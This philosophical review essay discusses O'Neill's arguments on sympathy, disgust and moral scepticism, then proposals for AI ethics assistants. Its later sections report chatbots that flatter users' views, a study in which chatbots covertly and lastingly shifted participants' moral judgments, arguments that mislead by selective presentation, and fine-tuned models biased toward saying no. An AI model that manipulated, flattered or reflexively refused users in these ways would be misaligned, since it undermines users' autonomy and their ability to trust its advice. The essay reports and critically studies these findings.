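People can also feel sympathy for pain that isn't there. O'Neill cites an experiment by Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues, who showed people videos of robots being treated in a violent or friendly way. The violent videos produced more physiological arousal and more negative feelings, and viewers said they felt empathy for the robot. Affection towards humans and towards robots produced similar patterns of brain activity, though violence towards humans produced a somewhat stronger response than violence towards robots.

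People also cry at films without believing that the actors are suffering, so O'Neill needs evidence that such feelings change what people believe. O'Neill points to reports of soldiers who risked their lives to rescue robots, and to an experiment in which Christoph Bartneck and Jun Hu told people to destroy robots they had just interacted with. The participants hesitated, and one said, "I didn't like to kill the poor boy." But they destroyed the robots, so whatever they felt, they can't have been very confident that it was murder.

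An invented example shows how such errors would affect someone who relies on sympathy. Suppose 20 of 100 beings are in pain, and a person feels sympathy for 16 of those 20 and for 24 of the other 80.

| | In pain | Not in pain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person feels sympathy | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Person feels no sympathy | 4 | 56 | 60 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

If the person believes a being is in pain whenever they feel sympathy for it, Roush's two probabilities are 80 per cent (16 of 20) and 70 per cent (56 of 80). Even with these fairly high probabilities, the person is right just 40 per cent of the time when they feel sympathy, because only 16 of the 40 beings that arouse it are in pain. They are right 93 per cent of the time when they feel no sympathy.

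These figures depend on how common pain is. If 80 of the 100 beings were in pain and the two probabilities stayed the same, about 91 per cent of the beings that aroused sympathy would be in pain. The same person's sympathy could therefore be a reliable guide to pain in an emergency ward but badly mislead them in a robot laboratory.

O'Neill's advice fits this well. O'Neill recommends having less confidence in the beliefs sympathy influences, at least until we know in which situations it goes wrong, but doesn't recommend ignoring sympathy. Anyone building an AI to warn people when they are reasoning badly would also need to know which situations those are.

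### Does disgust change moral judgments?

The argument about disgust matters only if disgust influences moral beliefs. O'Neill cited about ten papers suggesting that it does, and noted objections, including a meta-analysis by Landy and Goodwin (2015), *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* They collected experiments in which researchers made some participants feel disgusted by something irrelevant, such as a bad smell, and then asked everyone to judge moral offences. They found 31 published and 20 unpublished studies, with a total of 5,102 participants.

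On average, disgusted participants judged the offences more harshly by 0.11 of a standard deviation. Roughly, this means that a randomly chosen disgusted participant would be harsher than a randomly chosen other participant about 53 times in 100. The average was 0.17 in the published studies and 0.03 in the unpublished ones. When Landy and Goodwin corrected for studies that seemed to be missing from the published literature, the effect disappeared (−0.01). Disgusting tastes and smells seemed to have a larger effect than pictures, while imagining something disgusting had almost none.

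A newer meta-analysis by Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini (2025), *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality*, gives a larger figure for the effect of temporary disgust, 0.30, based on 61 studies. They found no clear sign of publication bias, but they included only peer-reviewed papers, and Landy and Goodwin had found almost no effect in unpublished studies. Salvo and colleagues also combined very different experiments. Tastes, smells and other sensory stimuli had an average effect of 0.41, while tasks involving washing or cleanliness had none. The true effect of irrelevant disgust is probably small, and may be zero for many ways of producing it.

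There is better evidence that people who are easily disgusted make harsher moral judgments. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023) combined data from 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23. But the causation may run the other way, since people who care a lot about rules may notice more dirt and bad manners. Landy and Piazza also report in *Re-evaluating moral disgust* that sensitivity to many other feelings predicts moral judgments, and that sensitivity to disgust predicts nonmoral judgments too.

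We should still trust a moral belief less if it depends on disgust. Small effects in these experiments don't refute this, because the experimenters tested disgust at something irrelevant. In O'Neill's example of the disgusting group, someone is disgusted by the people whose customs they are judging. That kind of disgust could be far more powerful, but it is harder to study, since people may feel disgusted by a custom because they already think it is wrong. O'Neill's paper therefore gives a good reason to be suspicious of disgust but little help in finding the beliefs that depend on it.

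### If disgust helps to make things wrong

Some sentimentalists think that people's feelings about an act, such as disgust, partly constitute its wrongness. On this view, when disgust spreads to a new custom, wrongness may spread with it, and the disgust isn't an error. O'Neill admits in a footnote that the argument requires rejecting this view. The argument is compatible with the idea that disgust is part of *judging* something wrong, since a judgment can contain a feeling and still be mistaken.

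The simplest sentimentalist view implausibly implies that if a town came to find left-handed people disgusting, being left-handed there would become at least partly wrong. Most sentimentalists would say that only some disgust counts, perhaps the disgust of someone who is calm and well informed. But knowing that the cockroach is sterile doesn't make the juice appealing, so information alone won't rule out the unwanted cases. Sentimentalists therefore have to say which disgust is appropriate, and disgust caused by an unrelated object is an obvious kind to exclude. If they exclude it, they agree with O'Neill about most practical cases.

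The assumption that moral facts are stable raises a similar problem for social constructivists. The argument works for them if societies make moral facts slowly, through agreements and institutions that people can defend. But norms vary a good deal between cultures, and a constructivist might think that whatever a society currently finds repugnant is wrong there. On that view, moral facts could change about as easily as disgust does, so O'Neill's premise rules out more views than it first appears to.

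### The dissertation's five targets

In the dissertation, O'Neill argued against five types of moral belief:

- beliefs about harm that depend on sympathy
- beliefs influenced by disgust
- certain political beliefs
- beliefs about punishment that are subject to irrelevant emotions
- beliefs about the fair distribution of resources

O'Neill thinks proximal causes are enough to show that the first four types don't track moral truth. Beliefs about punishment are perhaps the easiest case. If a judge gives a burglar a longer sentence because of anger about a parking ticket, we don't need to know how anger evolved to see that the judgment is faulty.

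Beliefs about fair distribution are different. When people divide food or money, the psychological process need not look defective, and what we know about it may be consistent with their beliefs tracking the truth. In this situation, O'Neill says we should look at distal causes, and concludes that the evolutionary origins of these beliefs give us no reason to think that they track the truth. This conclusion is weaker than the claim that they don't track it, and it is also more open to doubts about evolutionary history.

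O'Neill rejects the idea that only evolutionary arguments could cast doubt on morality as a whole. If every moral belief depended on the same unreliable psychological step, a proximal argument could discredit them all, but O'Neill doesn't claim to have found such a step.

### Doubting every norm at once

Some people nevertheless come to doubt all moral beliefs, perhaps because a debunking argument convinced them. In *A Normativity Wager for Skeptics*, O'Neill (2023) considers a Pyrrhonian sceptic whose doubts extend beyond morality. This sceptic has no view on whether there is any reason to do anything, even to pursue her own happiness or believe what the evidence supports. She also has no view on what she would have reason to do if there were such reasons.

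The philosopher Guy Kahane offers a wager against the view that nothing matters, modelled on Pascal's wager for believing in God. If nothing matters, it doesn't matter what you believe, so you lose nothing by believing that some things do. If some things do matter and your values are roughly right, that belief will keep you acting on those values.

Pascal's critics replied that there might be other gods, who would punish people for believing in his. O'Neill, following Martin Peterson, thinks Kahane's wager has the same problem. Suppose the sceptic used to have the values of Caligula and enjoyed torturing people. If she started to believe again that some things matter, she might go back to torturing people. If torture is in fact terrible, it would have been better if she had gone on believing that nothing matters. Kahane suggests that our values are at least somewhat more likely to be right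 than wrong. The sceptic has no opinion about that, and O'Neill isn't convinced that we are entitled to assume it either.

O'Neill therefore gives the sceptic a different choice, between trying to comply with any reasons that apply to her and not trying. If there are no such reasons, neither option has any value. If there are some, O'Neill argues, trying makes the sceptic more likely to act on them, and she doesn't have to guess whether they are reasons to be kind, obey the Bible or paint the world purple. So trying is the only option that could have any value, and O'Neill predicts that anyone who thinks this through will feel motivated to try.

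A demon might arrange things so that the world goes better if someone doesn't try to do what she has reason to do. O'Neill replies that if this person decided not to try *because* of the demon, she would already be trying to do what she had reason to do. The demon's arrangement can't be her reason for not trying, so it doesn't give her a reason not to try.

The reply is clever, but a more ordinary case is harder to answer. A sceptic might help strangers out of habit. If she starts trying to find out what she has reason to do, she might adopt a cruel theory and stop helping them. If there is reason to help strangers, she would then have done better not to try. O'Neill says trying is more conducive to compliance whatever reasons there are, but this seems too strong when the sceptic has no idea whether her inquiries will lead her towards the right answer. The problem of many possible moralities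 therefore still arises, though in a weaker form than in Kahane's wager.

If the wager works, it might motivate the sceptic to investigate what her reasons could be and to stay alive long enough to act on them, but it won't prove that anything matters or tell her what to do. She might also stop being a sceptic without being persuaded by an argument. It might just strike her that she has a reason to try, or she might try to make herself believe it, much as Pascal advised people to take up religious practices. O'Neill leaves open whether there is also a rational way out of scepticism.

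O'Neill's main claim is therefore a prediction about what people will feel. O'Neill reports feeling the motivation when imagining being the sceptic, and invites readers to try it. This is thin evidence so far, and O'Neill accepts that anyone who doesn't feel the motivation may have found evidence against the prediction.

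## Whether AI should help people make moral judgments

People who sincerely try to do what they have reason to do can still fail because they are tired, rushed or missing facts. Several philosophers have proposed AI systems to help them. O'Neill takes the idea seriously but thinks that users might be unable to tell whether such a system was working.

### Proposals for AI moral help

Savulescu and Maslen (2015), in *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, proposed an AI that would monitor, prompt and advise people as they make moral decisions. One part, the moral environment monitor, would track factors such as stress and lack of sleep. A manager who was about to sack someone after a bad night might get a warning and wait a day. Another part would take her through a series of questions, such as whether she expects to feel shame or remorse afterwards. Both parts could work without the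 system determining whether sacking the employee is right.

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, describe an AI adviser that would recommend particular actions. Their first example is someone who cares about the environment and wants to recycle a cup, but doesn't know what the cup is made of or where the contents of each bin go. They base the adviser on the philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer, an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact and is impartial, unemotional and consistent. Unlike Firth's observer, the adviser would take its values from the user, so its advice would always take the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". People who couldn't state their principles could answer questions about cases, or choose a ready-made version, such as one programmed by Catholic experts.

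An adviser like this would work as well for a psychopath as for a saint. Giubilini and Savulescu therefore propose that moral experts add filters, for example to stop it from recommending killing or stealing. They admit that killing or stealing is occasionally right, but think such cases are too rare to matter much.

Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, reply that values conflict every day. A filter against racial discrimination might block a user who wants to support minority-owned businesses. They also doubt that people have a stable set of values to give the adviser, because what someone cares about varies with the situation and with recent events. They think this flexibility is often useful. This objection is good against an adviser that asks about the user's values only once, but weaker against one that keeps asking. Some of the variation is also plainly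 unhelpful. The school head whose verdict depends on which file she reads first would presumably want to know that it does, even if her values are not fixed.

Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers object that an adviser of this kind leaves its user too passive, because she can act on the advice without understanding how it follows from her values. They propose a "Socratic Assistant" that would question her instead, so that she gets better at reasoning without it. It might ask for her evidence if she said that fish can't suffer, or ask what she thinks of angling if she said that hurting animals for fun is wrong.

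### Flora's lunch

O'Neill and colleagues discuss all these proposals in their chapter on artificial ethics assistants, by which they mean AI systems designed and used to improve human moral reasoning and decisions. In their main example, Flora is at a restaurant with friends who have been arguing about meat and the climate. She has to choose between local roast beef, chicken that probably came from a factory farm, salmon and vegan quinoa.

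Flora could go wrong in three ways. She could decide she ought to be a vegetarian and then order the beef because it smells good. She could misapply her values, for example by wrongly believing the local beef has a smaller carbon footprint than imported salmon. Or her values could be mistaken, for example if she cares too little about animals compared with people. The chapter is mostly about misapplying values, where an assistant seems most likely to help without telling Flora what to value.

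An assistant could help before Flora faces a decision or while she is making it. Preparatory help might train her to notice other people's feelings, or show her that she sympathizes more with cows than with chickens, a difference she considers a bias. On-the-spot help might pick out the dishes without meat. O'Neill and colleagues worry that people who rely on an assistant will lose moral skills, and they think nobody should release one without good evidence that this doesn't happen. Preparatory help carries less of this risk because it is meant to leave Flora with skills and knowledge of her own.

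They also distinguish individual value alignment, which means bringing Flora's judgments and decisions closer to her own core values, from moral improvement, which means making her judgments and decisions better, whatever she now values. Alignment may bring about moral improvement in someone whose values are roughly right. But if a man thinks that the suffering of foreigners doesn't matter, helping him act consistently on that view would make him worse. O'Neill and colleagues leave moral improvement aside and ask only whether an assistant could achieve alignment.

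Even alignment can be hard to recognize. Suppose a strict utilitarian's adviser tells her to give half her income to charity. Giubilini and Savulescu think that settling on a third, or deciding that utilitarianism is too demanding, could be a good result, because she would have brought her principles and her judgments about cases closer together. O'Neill and colleagues point out that she may simply have lowered her standards. She may have learned something if she changed her mind because she realized that she owes more to her children than to strangers, but probably not if she just didn't want to give up the money.

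### From ethics assistants to chatbots

The chapter appeared in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. O'Neill and colleagues thought the most feasible assistant in the near term would be a recommender system, like those that suggest songs, but designed to take account of a user's moral values. They noted that no existing system could do this in a fine-grained way.

People now put moral questions to general-purpose chatbots instead. Most of these are not artificial ethics assistants as O'Neill and colleagues define them, since nobody designed them mainly to improve their users' moral reasoning. Unlike a song recommender, they can give arguments in ordinary language. But *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they tend to affirm users' perspectives rather than question them. If Flora mentions that she is longing for the beef, a chatbot may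 give her mainly arguments for beef, which is the opposite of what Lara and Deckers wanted.

### Sensitive moral data

An assistant would have to learn Flora's values before it could align her choices with them. It could give her surveys much longer than the questionnaires of moral foundations theory, ask her questions to fill gaps in its information, or infer her values from her behaviour and that of similar people. It might end up with a detailed record of her moral outlook, including patterns she had never noticed.

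O'Neill and colleagues think many people would want to see this record. A landlord might want to know whether a tenant respects property, and a woman might want to know whether her fiancé thinks occasional affairs are acceptable. People also tolerate moral disagreement less than other kinds. Until now, they have learned about each other's values piecemeal, from gossip and from what others say and do. O'Neill and colleagues imagine employers testing applicants for moral purity and friendships ending over views that would otherwise not have come up.

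People who never used an assistant could be harmed too. If the data showed that users with certain shopping habits tend to excuse theft, a landlord could refuse to rent to anyone with those habits. In the interview with Eindhoven University of Technology, O'Neill gives similar examples of companies using harmless-looking data to infer that someone is likely to be a bad parent or to quit a job early.

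Some proposed benefits of AI advisers depend on sharing information about users' moral views. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that couples could share their advisers, so that one partner's adviser could take into account that the other is vegetarian when booking a restaurant. The same arrangement might also reveal what each partner thinks about having affairs.

O'Neill and her co-authors discuss a related danger in a 2025 article listed on PhilPeople, "Digital recording and the hazards of unbounded moralized judgment". They argue that the scale on which people now make and share photographs, audio and video threatens to radically change how we see and evaluate ourselves and others. A recording can expose someone to strangers' judgment for something they did, and moral data could also expose them to it for opinions they never acted on.

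Laws and better engineering could reduce these risks, and many countries already protect related information, such as how people vote. But chatbots have probably made the problem more urgent, because people give them personal information without anyone having to build a special system to collect it. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to tell a friend about her husband's affair, for example, reveals a good deal about three people.

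### Outside influence

Even a well-protected assistant would not draw only on Flora's values. Its designers decide what it learns from and how it presents her options. They have to put the options in some order, and order affects people's judgments. A company or political group might also want to influence her deliberately. O'Neill and colleagues think an assistant would very probably promote some values other than the user's, and that the user couldn't find out how. Flora could test it on questions whose answers she is sure of, but she doesn't need help with those.

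*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* shows how much advice can depend on a company's choices. The researchers asked two OpenAI models 1,000 times each whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem. GPT-4o answered yes 41.5 per cent of the time and o1-mini 99.2 per cent. Asked whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, GPT-4o never answered yes, but o1-mini did 40.1 per cent of the time. A user could therefore have got different advice just by switching models. The advice might vary less if the system had information about her values.

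*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) directly tests chatbots' influence on users. In the experiment, 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed eight of them with chatbots. Each participant discussed four scenarios with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to change the participant's judgments, and four with a control chatbot.

Participants' judgments moved in the intended direction, whether that was stricter or more lenient, and the effects were large (0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations). Two weeks later the effects were larger (1.0 to 2.1). The control conversations did not change their judgments. Participants found the two chatbots equally likable and convincing, and did not realise that one was trying to persuade them. The changes did not extend to their views about punishment.

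O'Neill and colleagues had assumed that, in the best case, a user takes an active part and has some idea of how the assistant is influencing her. These participants took an active part but had no idea how the chatbot was influencing them. The study is small, though, and the effect surprisingly grew after the conversations ended, so other researchers should try to replicate it. It is also better evidence of how someone could deliberately use a chatbot to influence people than of how chatbots usually influence them.

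Outside influence, such as Giubilini and Savulescu's filters, can be good. Most people would want the man who ignores foreigners' suffering to have an adviser with a few filters. But someone has to choose them, and a user who disagrees with that choice will get advice less aligned with her values. O'Neill and colleagues are therefore right that full personalization is impossible, and for some users it would also be undesirable.

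### Advice without adequate reasons

Suppose Flora's grandmother has grilled a chicken for her. Eating it is the best choice given Flora's values, and she does eat it, but only because an AI assistant recommended it. The philosopher Philip Nickel holds that a person acts morally only if she acts from an understanding of what morality requires and why. If he is right, Flora's act may not be a moral one, because she hasn't recognised that accepting the dish would show respect for her grandmother. O'Neill and colleagues add that she will be no better at deciding next time.

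Nickel's requirement gives Flora a reason to look for an explanation but not much reason to reject the advice. If she had good grounds to think the advice was right and no time to work out why, ignoring it would risk her grandmother's feelings for the sake of her own moral credit. The worry about next time is more serious, since it matters even to someone who cares only about results. *Limitations of Computational Morality* quotes a similar point by Sven Nyholm, who thinks it is easier to use AI to *act* as if one had some special intelligence than to become more intelligent by using it.

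Moral deference means accepting a moral judgment because someone or something else made it, without grasping the reasons. It may be acceptable between people in some cases, and O'Neill and colleagues mention low stakes and advice about how to put shared values into practice. They also cite Andreas Mogensen, who allows deference when we know we can't resolve a difficult issue and can reasonably expect others to do better. O'Neill and colleagues suspect that these exceptions may not cover AI, because we can hold people responsible for what they tell us but perhaps not a machine. This difference doesn't seem decisive, since people defer to moral teachers who died long ago and can no longer be held to account, and a chatbot at least has a company behind it. It is harder to show that we can reasonably expect a chatbot to do better than we would.

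O'Neill and colleagues accept that Flora doesn't have to defer if the assistant can give her adequate reasons. They say a natural first step would be for the assistant to share what prompted its advice, but they are pessimistic because the computation would probably be too complex for anyone to understand. But Flora can get a good reason without knowing what caused the output. A chatbot might point out that the chicken is already on the table, so refusing it would hurt her grandmother and wouldn't save that bird. Flora can judge this argument for herself, just as jurors can judge a barrister's argument without knowing whether he believes it. If the argument is good, she can use it again at the next family dinner.

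The problem is therefore most serious for systems that give only a verdict, and much less serious for chatbots that argue well. But even such a chatbot may rely on a factual premise Flora can't check, such as how a farm treats its chickens. It could also mislead her using only good arguments. If there are six reasons not to order the beef and four to order it, all equally strong, a chatbot that mentions only the four gives her genuine reasons for the wrong choice.

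People change their minds in response to a chatbot's arguments. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked 56 younger and 74 older adults about the trolley and footbridge cases, then showed them ChatGPT's arguments against their answers. The older adults were more likely than the younger ones to reverse their judgments. General trust in AI did not predict who changed, which suggests they were not simply deferring to a machine they trusted. But they may still have given in to arguments they hadn't properly understood.

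### When to trust a machine's judgment

In the undated Eindhoven interview, O'Neill uses a thought experiment about artificial general intelligence to consider when to trust an AI's moral advice. They define artificial general intelligence as a system that can act on its own in many different contexts and modify itself in pursuit of its goals. We might not fully understand how it worked, and we would sometimes disagree with its moral judgments. O'Neill asks how such a system could learn moral concepts and how we could evaluate its judgments.

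O'Neill wants to use the answers to assess simpler systems that already influence who gets a job, parole or government benefits. O'Neill thinks organisations have introduced many of these systems without evaluating them properly. One difficulty is that computer scientists have defined fairness in dozens of ways, and someone has to decide which definition suits a particular case.

The thought experiment is useful because it rules out trusting a machine simply because we agree with it. If we accept only judgments we already share, we don't need the machine. To accept others, we need some evidence that it is more likely to be right than we are, and we have no agreed list of correct moral answers to check it against. *AI Moral Enhancement* makes a related objection, that treating AI as an oracle that reliably gives the right answers presumes we already know many things we are still working out.

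One alternative is to ask people how good the advice is. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) took 20 dilemmas from *The Ethicist*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's *New York Times* column, and asked GPT-4 to answer them in his style. In a first study, 187 people, including academics, clergy and business students, judged the answers without knowing who had written them. Those who rated single answers found Appiah's and GPT-4's about equally useful, while those who chose between two answers preferred GPT-4's 57 per cent of the time.

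A second study divided 642 participants into three groups. In the first group, 72.6 per cent said, before seeing any advice, that they would rather consult a human expert than an AI. Another group saw an answer from each, with the sources shown, and 53.2 per cent judged the human's more useful. In the remaining group, which saw the answers without their sources, 46.3 per cent did. Meincke and colleagues conclude that people resist AI advice less once they have seen how good it is. But the first group was asked a different question from the other two, which may explain some of the drop.

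These results show that people like the advice, which is weak evidence that it is right. People may find an answer useful because it is clear or because it agrees with them. The experts' ratings might be better evidence, but only 17 experts took part.

It is easier to show that a system's judgments are unreliable. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that language models facing moral dilemmas were more biased than people towards doing nothing, and that most also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model with this bias says no when asked whether to leave the call and help, and also says no when asked whether to stay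 on the call rather than help. At least one of these answers must be wrong, as with the school head's two verdicts.

Cheung and colleagues think the biases probably come from the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot, which would make them another case of outside influence. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could affect models' answers. The models that Cheung and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Users can try a version of the test by asking a chatbot the same question the other way round. If the two answers conflict, that is a good reason not to rely on either, though consistent answers could still be wrong.
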